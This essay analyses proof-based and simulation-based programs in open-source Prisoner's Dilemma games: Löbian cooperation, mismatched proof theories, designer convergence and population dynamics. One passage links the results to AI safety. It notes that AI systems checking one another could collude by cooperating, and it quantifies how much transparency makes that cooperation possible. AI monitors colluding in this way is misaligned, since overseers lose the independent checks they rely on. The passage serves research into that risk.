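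Now let FairBot use PA+1. If PA proved that FairBot defects, PA would also prove that PA+1 is consistent, and would therefore be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom. PA+1 therefore proves that CUPOD finds no proof that FairBot defects, and so cooperates. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates too.

If CUPOD uses PA+1 instead, the same reasoning lets it prove that FairBot defects, so both defect. For any two theories PA+m and PA+n with m ≠ n, only the program with the stronger theory finds a proof.

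Unequal length limits can have the same effect. Suppose DUPOC's limit m has more digits than the number of characters CUPOD allows in a proof. CUPOD can't write down its opponent's code within its limit, so it finds no proof of defection and cooperates. DUPOC can easily prove this, so it cooperates too. With the sizes reversed, CUPOD proves that DUPOC defects, and both defect. This derivation assumes that the proof system writes numbers out in full. These gaps are extremely large, and much smaller ones are probably enough to change the outcome, since a proof that a bounded search fails can have polynomial length.

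### Which other pairs are still undecided?

The 2022 paper also left open how DUPOC(k) plays against DIMCID(k), which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects". The question was hard because one program's proof search might fail while the other's succeeded, and there was no obvious way to tell which.

Duclaux and colleagues found that DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough. Its conditional is logically equivalent to "I defect or my opponent defects", so any proof that DIMCID defects yields a proof of the conditional, which makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, a proof that DIMCID defects therefore exists. When DIMCID plays DUPOC, both defect, because DUPOC finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates.

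This also refutes the 2022 paper's claim, given as an easy exercise, that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. CIMCIC's similar rule doesn't have this problem. A proof that CIMCIC defects would also give a proof of its conditional, but finding that second proof would make CIMCIC cooperate. A sound theory therefore can't have a proof that CIMCIC defects that is short enough for the proof of the conditional to fit within the limit too.

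The match between CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) is harder. If CIMCIC proves its conditional, both cooperate. If it doesn't, it defects, and the outcome depends on whether CUPOD can prove that defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* notes that mutual defection would require a narrow coincidence in which a proof of CIMCIC's defection fits within k characters but leaves too little room for the few extra lines CIMCIC needs to prove its conditional.

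In the unbounded game, CIMCIC defects and CUPOD cooperates when both use PA. The argument is derived here. If PA proved that CUPOD cooperates if CIMCIC does, it would also prove that CIMCIC cooperates, and hence that CUPOD does. But CUPOD cooperates only if its search through PA's proofs fails, so PA would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. If PA proved that CIMCIC defects, it would prove that CIMCIC's search fails, and so again prove its own consistency. Neither program therefore finds a proof, and CIMCIC gets 3 while CUPOD gets 0.

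For bounded programs, Gödel's theorem no longer excludes these proofs. Duclaux and colleagues show that if either search succeeds, the system can prove its own finitistic consistency statement for proofs of up to about k characters, using a proof of about k characters. Whether it can do so is an unsolved question that also affects the single-theory bounded PrudentBot. They therefore reduce the match to this question but leave the outcome open.

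All nine undecided pairings among their twelve programs depend on questions of this kind, and all nine involve DUPOC or CIMCIC. One is DUPOC(k) against CupodTrollBot(k), which defects if it can prove that its opponent is exactly CUPOD(k) and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC isn't CUPOD, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. DUPOC also cooperates if it can prove in at most k characters that CupodTrollBot's search of up to k characters fails. Otherwise, DUPOC defects and gets 3 while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

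Games with more than two moves raise a similar problem. The 2022 paper adds a third move, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The goal is a program that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, defects if it can only prove mutual defection, and otherwise encroaches. The proof of mutual defection would have to account for the failed search for a proof of mutual cooperation, and it isn't clear how to apply the bounded Löb theorem there.

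### Do these programs do well in a population?

Duclaux and colleagues use the outcomes to study populations in which programs become more common when they score above average. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting an opponent, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Their main set has eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that simulate their opponents.

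All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, and in 955 it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot. DUPOC is the only program that both players use in every equilibrium with full cooperation, and each uses it with a probability of at least 1/9.

Two pairings in this set are undecided, and the simulations assume that the proofs DUPOC needs don't fit within the proof-length limit. Under the opposite assumption, 959 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. All programs share one proof-length limit and one proof system, so the simulations don't test what happens when independently written versions of DUPOC meet.

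In another variant, each program receives a probability for each possible opponent instead of its opponent's source code. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is above a chosen level of caution. DUPOC can then be exploited, because the actual opponent may not be one of those it has checked.

The programs cooperated fully only above a certain level of transparency. At a caution level of 0.8, information about each other's behaviour had to remove 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, while information about the structure of each other's code had to remove 57%. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

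Duclaux and colleagues are interested in this because some AI safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another. Cooperation between such systems would be collusion, so a designer might want to limit what they can learn about each other.

### How long would a match take to run?

Searching for a proof in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a computer that checked a billion billion texts per second would need more than 20,000 times the age of the universe to check every 20-character text. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

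Caspar Oesterheld has argued that it is more efficient for programs to simulate each other than to search for proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* replies that programs can try promising proofs first, which would let two DUPOCs finish almost immediately.

The exhaustive search has to stay in the code even if it never runs, because the Löbian argument relies on each program cooperating if there is *any* proof of at most k characters. If a designer deletes the search or stops it after an hour, that premise becomes false or at least unproved, and the opponent's proof no longer works as it stands.

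Trying a known proof first also doesn't help against DefectBot, because the proof would fail and DUPOC would still have to check every remaining text before defecting. The designer could let DUPOC stop as soon as it proves that the opponent defects. But this would make it a bounded version of RosserBot, and the order of its search might then affect whether other programs can prove that it cooperates.

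The 2022 paper conjectures that two DUPOCs with a guided search could cooperate when run on an ordinary computer. It proposes building them in an existing proof assistant, such as HOL or Coq, and asks how much the two implementations could differ and still finish in a reasonable time.

The Löbian argument uses the opponent's code only to show that the opponent cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof. A program could therefore be given a ready-made proof with only this fact left to fill in. The program only has to insert a number if the opponent is a copy with a different proof-length limit, but it has to verify unfamiliar code if the opponent is written in another language. That may take a long search unless the opponent's designer supplies the missing part. A program whose ready-made proof works only for near copies would, in practice, finish its search with few more partners than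 CliqueBot accepts.

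## Do mismatched proof systems stop designers from converging on one simple cooperator?

Suppose you have to submit a program to play against a stranger's, and you can't contact the stranger first. You might reason as follows. We both want a program that cooperates with others of its kind and that nobody can exploit. Many programs fit this description, but few are simple. If we each submit the simplest one, our programs will be the same, or nearly so, and we will both get a payoff of 2.

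This *convergence argument* resembles an older one about single moves. Barasz and colleagues quote Howard's version, in which two rational players in the same situation reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. They say one would expect to meet FairBots and PrudentBots in practice, but not oddities such as JustBot. They leave open whether this reasoning can be made formal.

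Nobody seems to have studied the convergence argument directly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that work on such games focuses on equilibria and neglects cases where players fail to coordinate on one. The closest discussion is in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), where Caspar Oesterheld says he thinks it is very difficult for designers to write matching programs without talking to each other, especially if they write them at different times.

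### Which program is the simplest?

Taken literally, the argument favors CliqueBot. CliqueBot is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy, and its code is much shorter than FairBot's because it needs no proof checker. But two designers who choose CliqueBot will probably write it differently. In Oesterheld's example, one writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". These programs defect against each other because their code differs.

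The designers must therefore also require that the program cooperate with versions of itself that somebody else wrote. This requirement is hard to state precisely. One candidate is that a program treat opponents alike if they behave alike, but Filan points out that the two CliqueBots *don't* behave alike, because each cooperates only with its own text. Oesterheld says that robustness is still an intuitive idea without a formal definition, and that a game theorist at a conference found this strange.

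FairBot has a better claim to being the simplest if we consider only programs that act on proofs about the opponent's move. Suppose a program asks a single question, either whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates or whether PA proves that it defects. Apart from rules that ignore the answer, there are four possibilities, worked out here:

| The program cooperates exactly when | Against its own kind | Who exploits it |
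|---|---|---|
| PA proves that the opponent cooperates (FairBot) | Both cooperate | Nobody |
| PA does not prove that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate | DefectBot |
| PA proves that the opponent defects | Both defect | DefectBot |
| PA does not prove that the opponent defects (CUPOD) | Both defect | FairBot |

Only FairBot is unexploitable and cooperates with its own kind.

Some rules that look more complicated are equivalent to FairBot's. A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* considers a program that cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates", and shows that it cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates. A similar argument, derived here, shows the same for CIMCIC with unlimited search. Let A be "CIMCIC cooperates" and B be "the opponent cooperates", so that A ↔ □(A → B).

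1. PA ⊢ □B → A (B implies "if A, then B", so a proof of B gives CIMCIC the proof it needs)
2. PA ⊢ A → □A (if CIMCIC's search succeeds, PA can check the proof it found)
3. PA ⊢ A → □B (A gives □(A → B), which combines with line 2)
4. PA ⊢ A ↔ □B (lines 1 and 3)

Three designers could therefore invent these three rules independently and still arrive at the same behaviour. With length limits, the match is only approximate, because each step of the translation adds some characters.

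### Does it matter that FairBot is a family?

Even if every designer chooses FairBot for its simplicity, they may choose different theories, proof codings and length limits. *FairBot* names a family of programs, and designers could easily disagree about which is simplest.

According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), players choosing an equilibrium independently are guaranteed a single focal point only if they measure salience in the same way and share conventions for breaking ties. People often favour an option because it is unique, central or extreme. But a designer who wants the weakest theory might choose PA, the weakest in the PA+n series, or a still weaker theory such as Elementary Arithmetic. Another might find ZFC the obvious choice because most mathematicians already accept it.

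For FairBots, such disagreements are mostly harmless. By the shared-core theorem, all these theories are compatible, so simplicity only has to lead the designers to the same family. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways to write each program. Two CliqueBots then match one time in 1,000, for an average payoff of 1.001. Two FairBots get 2 every time, provided the versions differ only in ways FairBot tolerates. This tolerance is the best reason to believe in convergence, since the designers don't need to share a precise notion of simplicity.

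The length limit causes more trouble, because a limit that is simple to write can be impossible to use. The expression 10^100 takes six characters, but exhaustive search is hopeless even for proofs of about 20 characters, which is too short for any proof about an opponent. A designer who wants the program to finish against every opponent therefore has to change the search method or use another kind of program, because choosing a smaller round number won't be enough. The convergence argument doesn't determine which of these changes to make.

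Tournaments suggest that such practical constraints matter. Filan took part in one where players submitted short JavaScript programs with a time limit. Many entries searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that would by itself mean the opponent cooperates. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, around 2014, in which many programs looked for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained the words and defected anyway. These players didn't converge on FairBot, but short programs and time limits leave little room for a proof search.

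### What changes when designers want to defect against CooperateBot?

A designer may choose PrudentBot to get 3 points against CooperateBot instead of FairBot's 2, and the choice of theories then matters much more. The table below follows from the rules derived earlier. PrudentBot (0, 1) looks for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot (1, 2) uses PA+1 and PA+2 instead. Both players get the same payoff in every match.

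| | FairBot over PA | FairBot over ZFC | PrudentBot (0, 1) | PrudentBot (1, 2) | CliqueBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot over PA | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| FairBot over ZFC | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| PrudentBot (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| PrudentBot (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

CliqueBot gets 2 against itself only if both designers wrote exactly the same text.

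The averages weight every opponent equally, which is arbitrary, but the individual columns are also informative. FairBot over PA does at least as well as every other program in each column except CliqueBot's. FairBot over ZFC does worse because neither PA+1 nor PA+2 proves that ZFC is consistent, so both PrudentBots reject it. Filan remarks that designers have to coordinate on proof systems, because it is hard for other programs to prove things about one whose system is too strong. In the table, this holds for the PrudentBots, but the two FairBots cooperate despite their different theories.

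A third PrudentBot could use PA to prove cooperation and do its check in ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent. It gets 2 against both FairBots and both other PrudentBots, and 1 against CliqueBot. It therefore equals FairBot over PA in every column, and it also gets 3 against CooperateBot.

This combination does so well because weakening your own cooperation theory or strengthening your own checking theory can only make the level rule's two conditions easier to meet. Designers therefore have a reason to choose a weak cooperation theory and a strong checking theory, whatever they expect others to choose. If they all do so, their programs cooperate.

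The advice fails if designers instead keep the checking theory a fixed number of levels, g, above the cooperation theory. Their programs then have types (m, m+g), and by the level rule two of them cooperate exactly when their values of m differ by less than g. Suppose each designer picks m at random from 0 to 9. With g = 1, they cooperate only if they pick the same number, so they average only 1.1. With g = 5, they cooperate 70% of the time and average 1.7. With g = 10, they always cooperate.

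A designer can also choose a very weak cooperation theory and still fail to get cooperation. Suppose one PrudentBot uses Elementary Arithmetic to prove cooperation and PA for the check. It cooperates with its own copy, because PA proves that Elementary Arithmetic is consistent. But when it meets the standard PrudentBot, its check requires PA to prove its own consistency, so both defect. Both designers used a stronger theory for the check than for proving cooperation, but they started from different base theories. Checking in ZFC would have prevented this.

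### What does a weak cooperation theory lose?

With unlimited search, a weak cooperation theory is no disadvantage against ordinary programs that always halt. If such a program cooperates, PA proves that it does, and ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that any other such program cooperates.

Using PA does mean losing cooperation with the unbounded WaitFairBot and, under practical length limits, with the bounded one too. This loss seems small, but it would be larger if many opponents relied on difficult mathematics to choose their moves.

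### Can one theory do both jobs?

PrudentBot needs two theories because it asks what its opponent does against DefectBot. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld calls this test hacky. It would be more natural for a program to ask what its opponent would do if the program *itself* defected. Oesterheld therefore suggests that the program first try to prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates", and defect if it succeeds. We can complete this suggestion with CIMCIC's rule and call the result ProbeBot:

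1. If PA proves "if I defect, my opponent cooperates", defect.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

ProbeBot defects against CooperateBot, and it is unexploitable because PA is sound. Oesterheld first thought such a program might work, then worried that an opponent couldn't prove that step 1 fails. We can settle this, at least for unlimited search, with the numbered worlds used earlier for PrudentBot and WaitFairBot. The table, derived here, gives the moves of the first and second program in each world.

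| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ProbeBots over PA | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| ProbeBot and FairBot, both over PA | D, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| ProbeBot over PA and ProbeBot over PA+1 | D, D | C, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |

Two ProbeBots cooperate if they use the same theory, even if different people wrote them. But ProbeBot and FairBot defect against each other. The rank-0 theorem predicts this for any such program that defects against CooperateBot. ProbeBots over PA and PA+1 also defect against each other, and the same calculation applies to any two different levels of the PA+n series. The program in *Yet More Modal Combat* has the same problem in its weak theory. A design that avoids DefectBot therefore looks simpler but depends more on which theory the designers choose.

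### Is the extra point worth having?

Designers may also disagree about whether to defect against CooperateBot. Oesterheld agrees that one shouldn't cooperate with a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it, but a CooperateBot from somebody who knows the field might be part of a larger strategy. For example, the designer could choose at random between CooperateBot and what Duclaux and colleagues call TitForTatBot, a program that cooperates only with agents that cooperate with CooperateBot.

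Suppose the designer submits CooperateBot with probability q and TitForTatBot otherwise. FairBot gets 2 in either case. PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, but TitForTatBot responds to this by defecting, which leaves PrudentBot with 1. Its average is 1 + 2q, so it does better than FairBot only if q is more than one half. At q = 0.2, for example, PrudentBot averages 1.4. (The calculation is derived here.)

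Filan replies that people do submit badly written programs to real tournaments, and that one wants to exploit these. A program could try to determine whether its opponent's designer was thinking strategically, but this would make the program more complicated, and so make it harder for other programs to prove that it cooperates. Two such programs might also reach different conclusions about the same situation.

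Some disagreement on this point does little damage, since FairBot over PA and the standard PrudentBot cooperate.

### Do programs that simulate each other avoid the problem?

A designer can also avoid choosing a theory. The *ε-grounded FairBot* cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, even with different values of ε, the chain of simulations ends with one that cooperates outright, and the others copy that move.

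Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this simulator also cooperates with proof-based programs. For a FairBot over a theory T, let S be the sentence "the simulator is certain to cooperate with FairBot" and F be "FairBot cooperates with the simulator".

1. T ⊢ □_T S → F (FairBot's code)
2. T ⊢ F → S (the simulator either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's cooperation)
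3. T ⊢ □_T S → S (lines 1 and 2)
4. T ⊢ S (Löb's theorem, for T)

FairBot finds the proof of S and cooperates, so the simulator does too. Oesterheld gives the proof for PA, but it works for any T that satisfies Löb's theorem and can prove what the two source codes do. The agents need no shared core, because the simulator has no theory of its own. CIMCIC cooperates with the simulator even more easily, because it can prove directly from the simulator's code that if CIMCIC cooperates, the simulator does as well.

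PrudentBot is less tolerant, because the simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The standard PrudentBot requires its opponent to be certain to defect against DefectBot, so it defects against the simulator. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot then averages 1.2 and the simulator 0.9. Oesterheld changes PrudentBot's check to require that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. Both programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. Designers have to agree roughly on an acceptable error rate, but PrudentBot's levels no longer matter in this match, because PA alone can prove how the simulator plays against DefectBot when no failed proof search is involved.

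Oesterheld concludes that these programs are robust even to the choice between quite different designs. Simulators, FairBots, CIMCICs and suitably tolerant PrudentBots all cooperate with one another, while CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. But every PrudentBot in this result uses PA and PA+1, so the result doesn't apply when a PrudentBot (0, 1) meets a PrudentBot (1, 2).

The simulator isn't strictly unexploitable either. DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε against it, while the simulator averages 1 − ε, so a designer who insists on unexploitability would reject it, however simple it is. With the payoffs used here, two simulators still form a program equilibrium if ε is at most one half, because no other program then averages more than 2 against a simulator.

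A small ε limits this loss but makes the programs slower. Two simulators need about 1/ε nested simulations on average, or roughly 100 if ε is 0.01. Filan finds this wasteful compared with a Löbian proof, whose length doesn't depend on ε. Simulating a FairBot also means running its proof search, so the simulator can't finish unless FairBot does.

Simulation has a practical advantage when the opponent is hard to analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that one can run a large neural network even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output. But the simple simulator doesn't extend easily to larger groups. With three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε they multiply faster than they stop.

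Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program read a sequence of random numbers that determines how deep its simulations go. Each program passes a shortened version of its sequence to every program it simulates, so all the simulations stop together. If all players share one sequence, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to. The construction also uses the same ε for everyone, so designers who can't communicate have two more things to agree on, the shared sequence and ε.

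Without shared randomness, no simulation-based program can achieve all of these outcomes. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, and then everybody gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. Each of the others detects this in its own simulations at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other, so they both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The deviator averages at least 10.75, and the others can't deter it by defecting either. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the simple simulator can sustain cooperation.

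### Could simple cooperators drift into exploitable ones?

Another objection to convergence is that FairBot doesn't penalize programs for being too trusting. If you are sure that your opponent will submit FairBot, you can submit CooperateBot, which is simpler and also gets 2. The same problem arises in a population of programs that copy themselves with occasional random changes. CooperateBots can accumulate among FairBots, because both score the same, until there are enough CooperateBots for DefectBots to thrive. Starting with PrudentBots doesn't seem to help much, because they may first drift into FairBots, which score just as well among PrudentBots.

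CliqueBots don't have this problem. In a population of identical CliqueBots, any changed program gets 1 instead of 2, so it doesn't spread. But CliqueBots defect against a program with a changed comment just as they do against one whose change makes it exploitable.

The danger for FairBots depends on how many remain when the defectors arrive. Let c be the share of CooperateBots in the population and f the share of FairBots, and let the rest be DefectBots. The average payoffs, derived here, are:

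- FairBot: 1 + c + f
- CooperateBot: 2c + 2f
- DefectBot: 1 + 2c

DefectBot does better than FairBot exactly when CooperateBots outnumber FairBots. If c = 0.6 and f = 0.3, for example, DefectBots average 2.2, FairBots 1.9 and CooperateBots 1.8, so defection spreads. But as long as there are any defectors, FairBots gain on CooperateBots and eventually outnumber them. From then on FairBots do best, and the defectors decline. So if more successful programs steadily become more common, DefectBots can't take over permanently unless the FairBots die out, which could happen by chance in a small population.

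PrudentBots provide some further protection while they remain in the population. Among PrudentBots, FairBots and CooperateBots with compatible theories, PrudentBots average 2 + c and FairBots average 2. The first CooperateBots to appear therefore give PrudentBots an advantage again. But PrudentBot doesn't detect every exploitable program. For instance, it cooperates with a program that defects only against opponents whose source code exactly matches DefectBot's. A defector with a changed comment would exploit that program.

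Mismatched theories weaken this protection. FairBots can drift from PA to stronger theories without lowering their payoffs against one another. Once the FairBots that PrudentBot's check rejects outnumber the CooperateBots, PrudentBot no longer does better than a FairBot that uses PA.

The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues give some evidence against the objection. Besides their main set of eight programs, they ran their population model on three other sets. In two of these, every sampled population again ended in full cooperation, and in the third, a set of ten programs, 97.5% did. But these simulations had no random mutations, so they don't test whether FairBots would survive long periods of drift.
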